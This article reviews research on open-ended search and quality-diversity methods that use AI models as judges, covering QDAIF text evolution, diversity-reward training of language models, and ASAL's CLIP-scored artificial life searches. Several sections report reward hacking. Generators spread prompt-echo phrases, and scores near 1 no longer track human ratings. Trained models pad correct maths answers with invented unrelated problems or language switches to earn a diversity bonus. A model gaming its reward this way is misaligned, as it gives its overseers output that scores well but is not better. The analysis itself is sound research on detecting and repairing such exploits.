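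In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve reward functions, written as code, without asking a model to judge each candidate. They train a separate controller on each reward, then test every controller on every reward. A reward survives only if its own controller scores higher on it than all the other controllers and random actions. This favours rewards that produce distinctive behaviour, but not necessarily worthwhile behaviour, so a reward for lying still on one's back could survive.

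Bolouri and colleagues also warn that when one model both chooses what to modify and makes the change, the population tends to narrow. They split the work between two separately prompted models, a planner that chooses what to modify and a mutator that writes the code. The final controllers were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planner. But the planner had access to the diversity score during the search, so this comparison has a weakness similar to that of ANNECS-OMNI. A second test avoided this weakness by using ten tasks in a simulated card game that the researchers had fixed before the search began. Controllers from the full system adapted to these tasks better than controllers from the version without the planner.

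## Text written to score well on quality and diversity

OMNI-EPIC's judge gave each proposal a single verdict. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which all four OMNI authors co-wrote, instead evolved short pieces of writing by comparing a judge's scores thousands of times and producing new texts from the winners. Language models wrote the texts, scored their quality and sorted them by features such as genre or mood. Unlike in the OMNI studies, people also rated texts that the search had kept.

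### One replacement in the archive

The method is a version of MAP-Elites. In one set of experiments, the archive is a row of 20 cells running from horror to romance, and each cell holds one story. The program puts a few stored stories into a prompt as examples, and a language model with 13 billion parameters writes a similar one. The model isn't trained on the scores, so it can adapt to the judge only through the examples in its prompt.

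A second model then answers questions about the new story, such as whether it is a good story on the requested topic and whether it is romance or horror. The program uses the probabilities of the two possible answers instead of the answer itself. In essence, the quality score is:

quality = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 and "no" 0.04, with the rest going to other words. The story's quality is 0.92 / 0.96, or 0.958. If "romance" gets 0.27 and "horror" 0.63, its position on the genre axis is 0.27 / 0.90, or 0.30. The cells are narrower towards the ends of the axis, and this story falls in one that covers 0.2 to 0.5. If that cell holds a story with a quality of 0.930, the program replaces it with the new one. If the stored story's quality is 0.970, the program discards the new one. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new story whatever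 its quality.

The usual measure of success, the QD score, adds up the quality of the best text in every cell, so its maximum here is 20. The replacement above raises it by 0.028. Putting the same story in an empty cell would have raised it by 0.958, so filling empty cells raises the score far more than improving texts already in the archive.

### What people thought of the texts

Bradley and colleagues tried the method on opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive, and on stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre, by how happy the ending was, or by both. Each run started from three hand-written examples and lasted 2,000 iterations. In every case, the search had higher QD scores than four simpler methods. But the same model both chose and scored the texts, as with OMNI-EPIC's measure of progress.

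As an outside check, six people rated five texts from each set on a scale from 1 to 5, and two people rated each text. The raters were co-authors and colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced each text. They also sorted the texts into categories, which the researchers used to calculate a human version of the QD score, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Human quality rating | Human QD score |
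|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | The same three hand-written texts | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | The same three, in varying order | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Random search | Any earlier text | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Quality only | The judge's 100 favourites | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Full method | Texts from the archive | 3.90 | 0.772 |

The full method's lead over the fixed prompt in the last column is negligible, given only 15 texts per row. People preferred the individual texts from the fixed prompt, but the comparison is a little unfair because those texts sometimes included whole passages copied from the hand-written examples. Breeding from the texts the judge rated highest, without an archive, did worse than the full method on both measures. Its later texts tended to share phrases and a style, which looks like collapse.

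The judge's category for a text matched a human rater's 73% of the time, as often as the two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same category other than "neutral", the judge's category matched theirs 95% of the time.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them into an archive of five genres and five tones, and rated them. After 200 iterations the QD score was 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for poems written from scratch. Bradley and colleagues report no human ratings of these poems. Among the published examples, GPT-4 gave 7 out of 10 to a limerick of the normal five lines and 9 to one with five verses. It also classified a three-line poem as a sonnet, presumably because the prompt asked only which genre on a list was closest. In most genres the higher-rated poems were longer, so a longer search might have gained points by adding verses. GPT-4's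 ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point, but they could be just as consistent if GPT-4 were biased toward longer poems.

A small test on code gives firmer evidence that the method can add variety without lowering quality. GPT-4 wrote 100 programs with the archive and 100 without it, all to sort a list under certain conditions. With the archive, 53 programs used an algorithm other than bubble sort, the most common choice, compared with 5 without it. Almost the same number passed the tests in both cases (77 and 78).

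### Scores close to 1

Bradley and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with the human ratings. Higher scores went with higher ratings over most of the range, but not between 0.995 and 1, where people may even have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. The researchers "suspect reward hacking", meaning that the generator may have found phrasings that raise the score without making the text better.

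Part of this has a more innocent explanation. The score measures the model's confidence that a text deserves a "yes", not how good the text is. A competent story and a brilliant one could both deserve a confident "yes". Going from 0.995 to 0.9999 raises the odds of a "yes" from 199 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, but people wouldn't necessarily notice any improvement. The ratings are also noisy, with the two raters differing by 0.9 points on average.

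Either way, the search keeps selecting on these differences. Once a cell holds a text that scores 0.995, every later replacement in that cell falls in the range where the score no longer predicts what people like. These replacements barely change the QD score, because raising all 20 cells from 0.995 to 1 adds only 0.1.

Runs that started without the hand-written examples are better evidence of an exploit. Their QD scores were comparable to those of runs with the examples, but people rated their texts 2.23 on average, against 3.90. The bad texts also shared an identifiable property. All the sampled opinions from one such run contained phrases like "Here is a random opinion piece", which resemble the wording of the generator's own prompt, and stories had stray titles.

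It is unclear whether the judge rewarded these phrases or simply did not penalize them. In the second case, copying alone could have spread them, because each stored text can serve as an example for the next. Adding such a phrase to ordinary opinions and scoring them again would show which happened, but Bradley and colleagues do not report doing this. Changing only one example in the prompt at a time removed the phrases and raised the human rating of the opinions from 1.7 to 4.3. The same change raised the rating of the stories sorted by genre only from 1.4 to 1.5.

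An embedding is an even weaker judge of quality. In an earlier blog post from May 2023, Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, the same team evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard* and scored each text by how similar its embedding was to that of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, one cell held the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard." Under this scoring, the highest possible score goes to the reference phrase itself, which isn't a review. Bradley and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on the vegetable opinions, using four versions of the search. People rated the texts 1.85 on average when the search used an embedding and 3.23 when it used a language model's answers.

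Much newer language models can still give high marks to bad prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and replaced their words with increasingly far-fetched ones from categories such as film noir and technical jargon. The models rated near-nonsense highly for literary quality, even with their reasoning features on. After Heilig published an earlier version of the test, GPT began calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. Recognising particular phrases would do little against a search, which can keep producing new ones. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the experiments, doubts that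 people differ much from the models in this respect.

### Correct answers followed by padding

An archive assigns each text to a cell according to how it differs from other texts, and keeps the highest-quality text in each cell. A text therefore cannot make up for poor quality by being unusual, unless its cell is empty. It can do so when a model is trained on the sum of a quality reward and a diversity reward.

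Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models in this way. For each prompt the model writes k answers, usually four, and training increases:

r₁ + … + rₖ + α · log det(L + I)

Here r is the reward for each answer and α is the weight on diversity. L is a table of the similarities between the answers' embeddings, and its determinant grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. Adding the identity matrix I keeps the logarithm from becoming very negative when two answers are nearly the same. The full objective also penalises the trained model for moving too far from the original.

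The average distance between answers is a simpler measure than the determinant, but it can be large even when the answers fall into only two groups that are far apart. The determinant closes this loophole. When asked 100 times for a city to visit, a model trained without any diversity reward recommended Tokyo 97 times. With average distance as the reward, 85 of the 100 answers were New Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, though it still named Budapest 45 times.

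Chen and colleagues at first rewarded answers to school mathematics problems only for reaching the correct final result. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In the published example, it correctly works out that a girl called Gretchen has 110 coins, then writes an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

A case with two answers shows why this raised the reward. The determinant is 4 − s², where s is the similarity between the answers. Two correct solutions to the same problem look much alike, so let s be 0.9. With α = 1, the total reward is 1 + 1 + log 3.19, or 3.16. If unrelated padding lowers the similarity to 0.2, the total rises to 1 + 1 + log 3.96, or 3.38. The correctness test checks only the final result, while the embedding covers the whole response, so the padding raises the diversity term without lowering the correctness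 score.

To stop this, the researchers multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so padding about powers of 5 would shrink the bonus. The model still found padding that earned the bonus. Given a problem about how long Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it answered correctly, then invented and solved another problem about walking Bobby's dog. The added text shared a name and a style with the prompt, so it seemed relevant, and it still made the response different from the others.

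The padding disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the test of correctness with a reward model. They explain that a reward model scores the whole response, so irrelevant text can lower the score. The trained model solved 76.3% of test problems at the first attempt, about the same as the 76.8% it solved when trained without the diversity term. With ten attempts, it solved 91.2%, up from 87.9%. These figures come from checking the solutions, so they don't depend on the reward model's scores.

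Grading the whole response lowers the score of padded text, but a large enough diversity bonus can still outweigh that loss. Reducing the weight on I from 1 to 0.1 penalizes similar answers much more heavily. In the two-answer case, it raises the gain from lowering s from 0.9 to 0.2 from 0.22 to 1.07. When the researchers made this change on a set of general instructions, with the reward model still grading whole responses, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96 and the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A reward model can also have flaws, like those that Gui and colleagues found on code.

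*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar exploit with a different reward formula, which multiplied correctness by the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. A wrong answer scored zero, but adding unusual words to a correct answer could still raise its score. The model often switched to another language or wrote about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on competition problems was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% it reached without a diversity reward.

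Here the researchers kept the test of correctness and changed the measure of difference. They trained a classifier on labels from a larger language model to decide whether two solutions were equivalent in meaning. Accuracy rose to 26.9%. The classifier may have learned to ignore irrelevant additions, which an embedding of the whole response does not do. The two studies used different models and problems, so they don't show which repair is better.

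### Learning from people which differences matter

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what counts as different, by naming an axis or choosing an embedding. Bradley and colleagues found a drawback of this when they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a human writer would care about.

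Quality Diversity through Human Feedback, by Ding and colleagues, learns its axes of diversity from people's judgments of similarity, so no one has to name them in advance. On the simulated robot arm, the version that Ding and colleagues updated during the search scored 72.5, while methods that just found the features that vary most in the data scored at most 53.0. They also found that the search did better the more accurately the learned measure predicted human judgments it had not been trained on. Researchers could therefore test the measure during a run and collect more judgments if it predicted poorly.

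For pictures of a bear in a national park, the learned axes corresponded roughly to object size and landscape type, though nobody had specified either. In the user study, 66.7% of participants thought the method's images were more varied, and 24.8% chose the simpler method's. This is better evidence than the automatic measure of variety, which came from the same model that supplied the similarity judgments for training.

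Variety also helped with accuracy. Image generators often mix up the parts of a prompt such as "a brown car and a red clock" and colour the car red. Participants judged the new method's images more accurate for 52.8% of such prompts and the simpler method's for 40.6%, even though the simpler method picked the images CLIP scored as the best matches.

Judging similarity does not by itself prevent padding. A person could reasonably call two solutions to Gretchen's problem different because one is followed by a question about powers of 5. The person would have to be told to ignore irrelevant text, or asked separately whether the difference was worth having.

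### From good writing to interesting discoveries

The padding exploit could easily occur in a search for interesting things, because it requires only a success test that ignores part of the artefact and a novelty measure that covers all of it. In OMNI-EPIC, for instance, scenery that the robot never touches could make an environment's embedding novel, while the success check covers only the goal. A judge that is given the whole environment might detect the padding.

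The repair is harder to apply to open-ended search. A mathematics problem determines what belongs in the answer, so a second problem about a dog is clearly a fault. An open-ended search has no such prompt, and an unrelated addition may be the start of something worthwhile. Penalising irrelevance strongly enough to stop padding could also stop the search from exploring new directions.

Scores close to 1 cause the same trouble for interestingness if a search selects by the probability that a model calls something interesting. One precaution is to treat all scores above some level as equal. Bradley and colleagues used a pass mark of 0.8 in some of their comparison methods, because texts with that score generally had high human ratings. But a trick that reliably passes can still spread, as with any filter.

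Judging quality also differs from judging interestingness in what counts as an improvement. A story with a few words changed can replace the original in its cell if it scores higher on quality, so the search may spend hundreds of iterations making small edits to one plot. A judge that compares each candidate with the archive, as OMNI's does, could reject the revision as a repeat.

Human ratings are also a less certain guide than a correct answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a study of training models to tell stories, calls human evaluation the gold standard for creative writing but notes that it is expensive and raters often disagree. So researchers still use models as judges, now with more detailed instructions. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories. At every training step, a frontier model scores each story on several separate qualities and cites evidence from the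 text. Three of the scores are for faults that the researchers identified by comparing model-written stories with human ones, and one of these covers predictability and cliché. Scoring predictability comes closer to judging interestingness than asking a yes-or-no question about quality, but the list can include only faults that someone has already noticed, and training may produce others.

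## ASAL: searching Lenia and other artificial worlds with an image model

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched five families of artificial life simulations, mostly using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, as the judge. Their method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), puts more optimization pressure on its judge than OMNI or OMNI-EPIC did. It turns CLIP's embeddings into a numerical score, and some of its searches improve that score over hundreds of thousands of simulations. But the search has less freedom than a language model, which can add a stray phrase to any text it writes. ASAL can change only the rules and starting state of a simulated world, and the judge receives whatever picture those rules produce.

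### Worlds made of rules

Artificial life researchers build simulations in which simple parts follow simple rules, then study what emerges. Nobody can reliably predict the outcome from the rules, so they have mostly chosen rules by intuition and trial and error. A substrate is a family of such simulations whose parameters a search can vary.

In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Life-like cellular automata are the variants that use other numbers. A rule gives an outcome for each combination of the cell's state and its number of live neighbours, from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules.

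Lenia replaces the live and dead cells with values that change smoothly in space and time. Its patterns can look like microorganisms, with soft, rounded bodies that hold together as they glide. The other substrates in ASAL are Boids, which imitates flocking birds; Particle Life, in which coloured particles attract or repel one another; and neural cellular automata, in which a neural network updates every cell.

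| Substrate | What the search can vary | What ASAL searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Life-like automata | 18 yes-or-no entries | Continuing novelty |
| Particle Life | 42 numbers for attraction and spacing | Prompts, variety |
| Boids | Weights of the network that steers each bird | Prompts, variety |
| Lenia | 45 numbers for the rules, 3,072 for the starting state | Prompts, variety |
| Neural cellular automata | Weights of the network that updates each cell | Sequences of prompts |

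### Three scores from one model

CLIP has one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for text. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The similarity of two embeddings therefore indicates how well a phrase fits an image, or how alike two images are.

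Let e(t) be the embedding of the picture that a simulation shows at time t, and let p(t) be the embedding of a phrase that the researcher has chosen for that time. ASAL's first score rewards simulations that match the phrases:

match = average over t of sim(e(t), p(t))

When the search is given a single phrase, such as "a caterpillar", it compares only the final picture of each simulation with that phrase. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tries 16 sets of parameters and shifts the next round's sets towards the better ones. Over 10,000 rounds, this takes 160,000 simulations for one phrase.

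The second score is for open-endedness. It compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run:

repetition = average over t of [highest sim(e(t), e(t′)) for any t′ < t]

A low value means the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. Searching for low values is novelty search with a learned distance, applied to the history of one simulation.

The third score compares whole simulations. If e(θ) is the embedding of the picture from simulation θ, then:

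overlap = average over θ of [highest sim(e(θ), e(θ′)) for any θ′ ≠ θ]

Kumar and colleagues call the search for low overlap "illumination" because it is meant to reveal everything a substrate can do. Their program keeps 8,192 simulations. In each round it adds 32 mutated copies, then removes the 32 simulations that are closest to their two nearest neighbours. After 100,000 rounds, it has tried 3.2 million mutants. The score measures only how much a simulation's picture differs from the others, not whether the simulation is good.

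### An illustration: development against changing texture

The repetition score can favour the wrong simulation. As an illustration, take two invented runs of four frames each. In one, a blob grows a membrane, stretches and divides, so each frame resembles the one before. In the other, the whole grid switches between textures such as stripes, dots and speckles, and no structure develops. The similarities in this table are made up:

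| Frame | Developing run: similarity to earlier frames | Highest | Texture run: similarity to earlier frames | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average | | 0.89 | | 0.80 |

The texture run scores higher because it repeats itself less. Yet the developing run ends further from its starting point. Its first and last frames have a similarity of 0.70, while every pair of frames in the texture run has a similarity of at least 0.75. The score measures the size of each change but not whether the changes build on one another.

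The result also depends on how often the program samples frames. If it sampled only the first and last, the developing run would score 0.70 and the texture run 0.79, which reverses the ranking. When Kumar and colleagues searched the automata, they sampled 32 frames from 2,048 steps, about one every 64. An automaton that develops slowly on that timescale could rank below one that keeps changing without developing.

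A longer history gives some protection. An automaton with only five textures would have to repeat one by the sixth frame, which would lower its score, but an automaton that kept producing new textures would avoid this penalty. Kumar and colleagues ran each rule from 256 random starting states, which averages out lucky starts but doesn't remove a general bias toward changing texture.

### What the searches found

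Kumar and colleagues judged from the pictures that the search worked well for single phrases in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life. When it failed, they mostly blamed the substrate's inability to form the shape. They also used CLIP to measure their results, and reported that a caterpillar emerges in Particle Life only with at least 1,000 particles. This measurement used the same score that the search had optimized, so a flaw in how CLIP scores caterpillars would affect both the search and the measurement.

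With neural cellular automata, ASAL searched for a rule that would produce a sequence of pictures, such as "one cell" followed by "two cells". The paper argues that such a rule must allow self-replication. But the score depends only on the pictures, so a rule that draws a second cell from scratch would score as well as one in which the first cell copies itself.

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 Life-like automata for open-endedness, so they needed no search algorithm. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. That is reassuring, since people have found it fascinating for decades, but it is only one data point. A score unrelated to interest would put any given rule in the top 5% one time in 20, and the top 5% contains about 13,100 rules. The highest-scoring automata produced intricate patterns that neither froze nor exploded, and they lay close together when plotted by their embeddings.

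An exhaustive search can't create new candidates, but it evaluates every candidate on the list, including any whose scores are too high. As in the Mathlib example, these could fill the top places even if they are too rare to noticeably change the score's average accuracy.

*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) compared these scores with whether a rule produces self-replicating patterns. Yin ran the same 262,144 rules and flagged the 7.7% in which patterns multiplied. The rank correlation between this label and ASAL's open-endedness score was effectively zero (−0.002). As Yin points out, many self-replicating rules look repetitive and a novelty score should mark them down, so this result is not evidence of an exploit. The label is also rough. When Yin reran a sample of the rules for twice as long, the same test flagged 66% of those it had not flagged before. Still, a high ASAL score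 evidently doesn't indicate whether a rule supports self-replication, one of the basic abilities of living things.

Illumination produced what Kumar and colleagues call atlases, which are maps that place similar-looking simulations near each other. The Lenia atlas has many forms that resemble microscope images of cells and bacteria, many of which the researchers had not seen before. In Boids, the search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle. The atlases show far more variety than random samples do, which makes them more useful for finding out what a substrate contains.

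### The claim of human alignment

Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe CLIP's measurements as "human-aligned" and say that an open-ended search finds worlds that stay interesting to a human observer. They report no human study that tests either claim. They rely on earlier research, which found that features learned by large vision models often agree with people's judgments of visual similarity.

That research supports using CLIP to tell whether two pictures look alike, but not whether they are interesting. A person could see that two textures CLIP rates as very different do look different, and still not want to see either again.

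Kumar and colleagues repeated the illumination of Lenia and Boids using two alternatives in place of CLIP: DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, and raw pixels. They thought CLIP was slightly better than DINOv2 at producing variety that people would recognise, and that both were much better than pixels. They judged this by looking at the results themselves, without blind ratings or a numerical comparison.

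Comparing pixels works poorly because two images can differ at most pixels and still show the same thing. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) gives two examples. If a creature moves from one corner of the frame to another, most of its pixels change, although it is the same creature. Two samples of random noise also differ at almost every pixel, although a person would call them the same. A search that rewards pixel differences would therefore collect shifted copies and random noise. An image model trained to recognise things regardless of position avoids much of this problem.

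The same paper warns that simulations, especially cellular automata and sparse clouds of particles, can produce pictures unlike those that image models were trained on. The model's distances may then be noisy or depend on visual details that don't matter to the simulation. Gui and colleagues' analysis of uneven errors showed that a judge that is erratic on unfamiliar candidates can give them the most extreme scores. Noisy pictures also caused trouble when model agents took over the choices in Picbreeder.

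A direct test on the automata would take fairly little work, because the scores already exist. Researchers could draw 20 rules from each of several bands, such as the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% (the smallest band still contains 26 rules). Without knowing the scores, people would then rate videos of these rules mixed with videos of randomly chosen ones. If ratings rose from band to band, the score would deserve some trust even for the highest-scoring rules. If ratings stalled or fell near the top, the researchers could look for what the top rules had in common.

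### Where CLIP and people disagree

CLIP's scores followed human opinion only loosely for another kind of picture, AI-generated paintings. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) used 953 paintings that 12 image generators had made from 73 prompts. It compared CLIP's similarity between each painting and its prompt with people's ratings of how well the painting followed the prompt, which took into account subject, style and visible defects.

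Across nine versions of CLIP, the correlation with the average human rating was between 0.38 and 0.44, with larger versions doing a little better. The correlation between different people's ratings was about 0.7.

Some of the disagreement concerned things an artist would consider basic. One painting contained only one knight, although the prompt described two fighting on horseback. People marked it down, but CLIP still gave it a high score. CLIP's embeddings also captured almost nothing about defects such as extra fingers. When Asperti and colleagues used a linear formula to predict people's ratings of defects from the embeddings, it explained almost none of the variation. Adding the human defect ratings to CLIP's scores raised the correlation with people's overall ratings to almost 0.5.

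CLIP was also much better at recognizing a picture's subject than its style. For 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, the best version picked the right summary from the full set about 83% of the time. No version named the right style more than 46% of the time, although many of the mistakes were between related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. Asperti and colleagues attribute this to the captions CLIP was trained on, which usually describe what a picture shows and seldom how the artist painted it.

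The failure to notice defects is the most worrying result for a search. If two Lenia patterns look equally like a caterpillar in outline but one is a mess up close, CLIP may not score the cleaner one higher. The search wouldn't drift towards messy patterns unless the mess happened to raise their scores.

Nobody had adjusted these paintings to raise CLIP's score. Asperti and colleagues mention earlier work that did make such adjustments. Researchers who used gradients to build images that matched harmless phrases often got sexual or otherwise unsuitable ones. Others showed that an attacker with full access to a CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images could defeat it. Ding and colleagues found that even choosing among ordinary images can go wrong when the prompt describes two objects.

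### What a narrow substrate prevents

A search can exploit CLIP only if the substrate can produce an image that does so. Someone who can set every pixel freely can build almost any pattern, including one that CLIP scores highly but that means nothing to a person. A Life-like automaton has just 18 rule entries to adjust, and each affects the whole grid at every step, so the search can't change one corner of the image on its own to raise the score.

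Kumar and colleagues discuss this freedom for a different reason. They note that the most expressive substrate would let the search choose every pixel of a video. They call such a substrate useless for studying emergence, because the search would set the result directly and nothing would emerge. They recommend substrates that build in as little information as possible but can still produce a great deal. They also left neural cellular automata out of the search for open-endedness because they suspected that these were too expressive and might not yield meaningful structure.

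Both remarks are about getting scientifically useful results, but they apply equally to exploitation. A constrained substrate makes some loopholes unreachable, along with some good artefacts. Lenia could not form every shape that the prompts described, and early trials suggested to Kumar and colleagues that neither Lenia nor Boids could sustain novelty for long.

The protection differs a lot between substrates. In Lenia, the search can vary 3,117 numbers, of which 3,072 describe the starting state, a patch of 32 by 32 cells with three values each. This patch is in effect a small picture that the search can edit freely. Lenia's rules then transform it for 256 steps, so little of the original picture may survive, but the search has much more room for fine adjustments than it has with 18 entries.

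Of the worlds ASAL searches, neural cellular automata come closest to letting the search set each pixel freely. For these, Kumar and colleagues replaced evolution with a million steps of gradient descent, which calculates how to change each of the network's weights to raise CLIP's score. Researchers also used gradients to build unsuitable images from harmless phrases, and here gradients can adjust a flexible network that controls every cell. An exploit is therefore more likely with these automata than anywhere else in ASAL. The published sequences look sensible, but there are only a few, and the network must produce several different pictures in order, which is harder than matching one phrase.

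Two design choices can weaken the protection further. First, the cell values in a neural automaton have no inherent visual meaning, so the method lets the search adjust how the program draws them. The search could then improve the picture without changing the life form. Second, the single-phrase score covers only the final picture, so a cloud of particles that looks like a caterpillar only at that moment scores as high as a stable caterpillar that crawls. Scoring several moments with the same phrase would fix this.

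### A second model chooses the targets

In ASAL, a person writes the phrases. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAL++, in which a person writes the first phrase and Gemma-3, a small Google model that accepts text and video, proposes the later ones. The system first optimises Lenia to match the human phrase, such as "a microbe". Gemma-3 then gets a video of the result and proposes the next target. The search continues from the best parameters so far, and the cycle repeats until there have been eight targets, each with 2,000 optimisation steps.

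In one version, the simulation has to match only the newest target. In the other, it has to match all the targets in order, so a single run might start as a microbe, turn into clusters and end with the clusters moving. Baid and colleagues tried both versions with nine starting phrases.

They measured novelty with ASAL's formula, subtracting the similarity from 1 so that a higher score means more novelty. The table gives the average score over all eight rounds and the change from the first round to the last.

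| Version | Average novelty | Change from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Newest target only | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.004 |
| Whole list of targets | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

The first change is suggestive, and novelty rose for seven of the nine phrases, but a two-sided t-test on the nine values gives t = 2.25, just below the 2.31 needed for significance at the 5% level. The second change is indistinguishable from zero.

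Another weakness of the comparison is that the first round had 2,000 steps of optimisation while the last built on 16,000, so some of the gain could come from the extra steps rather than the new targets. A long run with one fixed target would have settled this. The score also measures novelty within each simulation, so the more striking claim, that the forms differ greatly from one round to the next when only the newest target counts, depends on looking at the pictures.

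However, the search selected for a closer match with Gemma-3's targets, not for this novelty score. The novelty figures are therefore less open to exploitation than those in ASAL's own search of the automata, although CLIP supplied both.

### Faults in ASAL++

Gemma-3's proposals drifted towards biology. When the starting phrase was "a pepperoni pizza", it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence" rather than anything related to pizza. Baid and colleagues suspect that pictures like Lenia's are associated with cells and organisms in its training data. The researchers' own instructions may have contributed, because in the prompt for the version with the whole list they asked for lifelike behaviour and mentioned recreating the evolution of life.

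In that version, the proposals also became repetitive. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 suggested "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Even a new proposal had less influence as the list of targets grew. For example, if a change to the simulation improves its match with an eighth target by 0.04 but lowers its match with each of the other seven by 0.01, the total falls by 0.03 and the search rejects the change. Successive simulations therefore tended to look alike.

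Some patterns died out and left an empty screen. The screen was more likely to stay empty when the whole list of targets counted. When only the newest target counted, later rounds often brought the patterns back.

| Fault | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to biological words | Collapse | The proposals covered a narrow range of subjects |
| Repeated proposals | Collapse | The model returned to the same idea |
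| Successive simulations look alike | Collapse | Old targets outweighed the new one |
| Patterns vanish | Substrate limit | Nothing in Lenia stops its total mass from falling to zero |
| Mostly round shapes | Substrate limit | Lenia's rules favour radial symmetry |

None of these is a clear exploit. Vanishing patterns might have been one if CLIP had scored blank screens as a close match for some phrase. But an exploit should become more common with more optimisation, and Baid and colleagues found that more optimisation often led to fewer vanishing patterns and better likenesses. Doubling the steps for "a caterpillar", for example, gave a shape much more like a caterpillar.

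The proposals collapsed into a narrow range because of Gemma-3 itself, its instructions and the videos it received. Training was not the cause, since Gemma-3 was not rewarded for targets that scored well and so had no opportunity to learn which phrases CLIP would match easily. A larger model might do better, since the version used had only 4 billion parameters.

To reduce collapse, Baid and colleagues suggest raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and using a quality-diversity archive. They also sampled several proposals at each round to grow branching trees of simulations, whose branches looked very different after a few rounds. For vanishing patterns, they tried Flow-Lenia, a variant that conserves mass so that patterns cannot disappear, but it produced no interesting behaviour in early trials.

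### Going back to a formula

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues avoid CLIP's weaknesses by searching without the image model. Their formula tracks how differently the parts of a simulation move, then measures how much this variation changes when averaged over longer and longer periods. The score is zero if everything moves alike. It is also zero for a fixed mixture of fast and slow parts, because the variation stays the same over time.

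The formula measures the motion of particles or cells rather than an image, so changes in texture or drawing style can't raise the score unless the motion changes too. In Flow-Lenia, Life-like automata and a version of Particle Life, the search found rules that scored higher than random ones. An image model was used only afterwards, to check whether different futures of a simulation looked different.

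A formula brings back the older problem of measuring too little, since motion can vary over many timescales without being worth watching. The Flow-Lenia search could also choose the time lag used to measure motion, and the researchers then scored the random rules at that same lag. This favoured the optimised rule, because the lag had been chosen to suit it.

The team had planned to test whether its simulations were as rich as those found with neural-network judges, but could not find a satisfactory way to measure richness. So it is unclear whether the explicit formula finds anything people would prefer to ASAL's discoveries.

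### Describing a world without steering it

A model can also analyze an artificial world without selecting anything in it. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid on which 20 agents, each controlled by a language model, look for food, exchange messages, reproduce and die. They can also leave written objects, such as maps, plans or manifestos, for others to read and revise. Runs last up to 3,000 steps.

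A separate program, the AI Anthropologist, uses Claude models to read the logs. It labels behaviour such as cooperation or deception, traces which texts build on earlier ones, and rates each text's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written before. The ratings never go back into the simulation. Agents survive by finding energy, and a text lasts if its author gives it a long life or others keep revising it, regardless of its novelty rating. The paper gives this separation as one reason agents cannot learn to exploit the ratings.

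The judge can still make mistakes, but the simulation doesn't multiply them, as a search that bred from the top-rated texts could.

With plentiful food and a longer memory, 1.06% of the agents' texts had high novelty ratings, compared with 0.21% under the standard conditions. A search that chose conditions by this rating would have selected plentiful food and a longer memory, even though the longest chains of texts building on one another were shorter under those conditions, averaging 102 links compared with 175 under the standard ones. The paper concludes that the extra novelty was mostly noise and that cumulative growth needs other measures, such as the depth of these chains.

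Agents instructed to be creative wrote more texts each, about 9.6 compared with 5.3, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average instead of 1,671.

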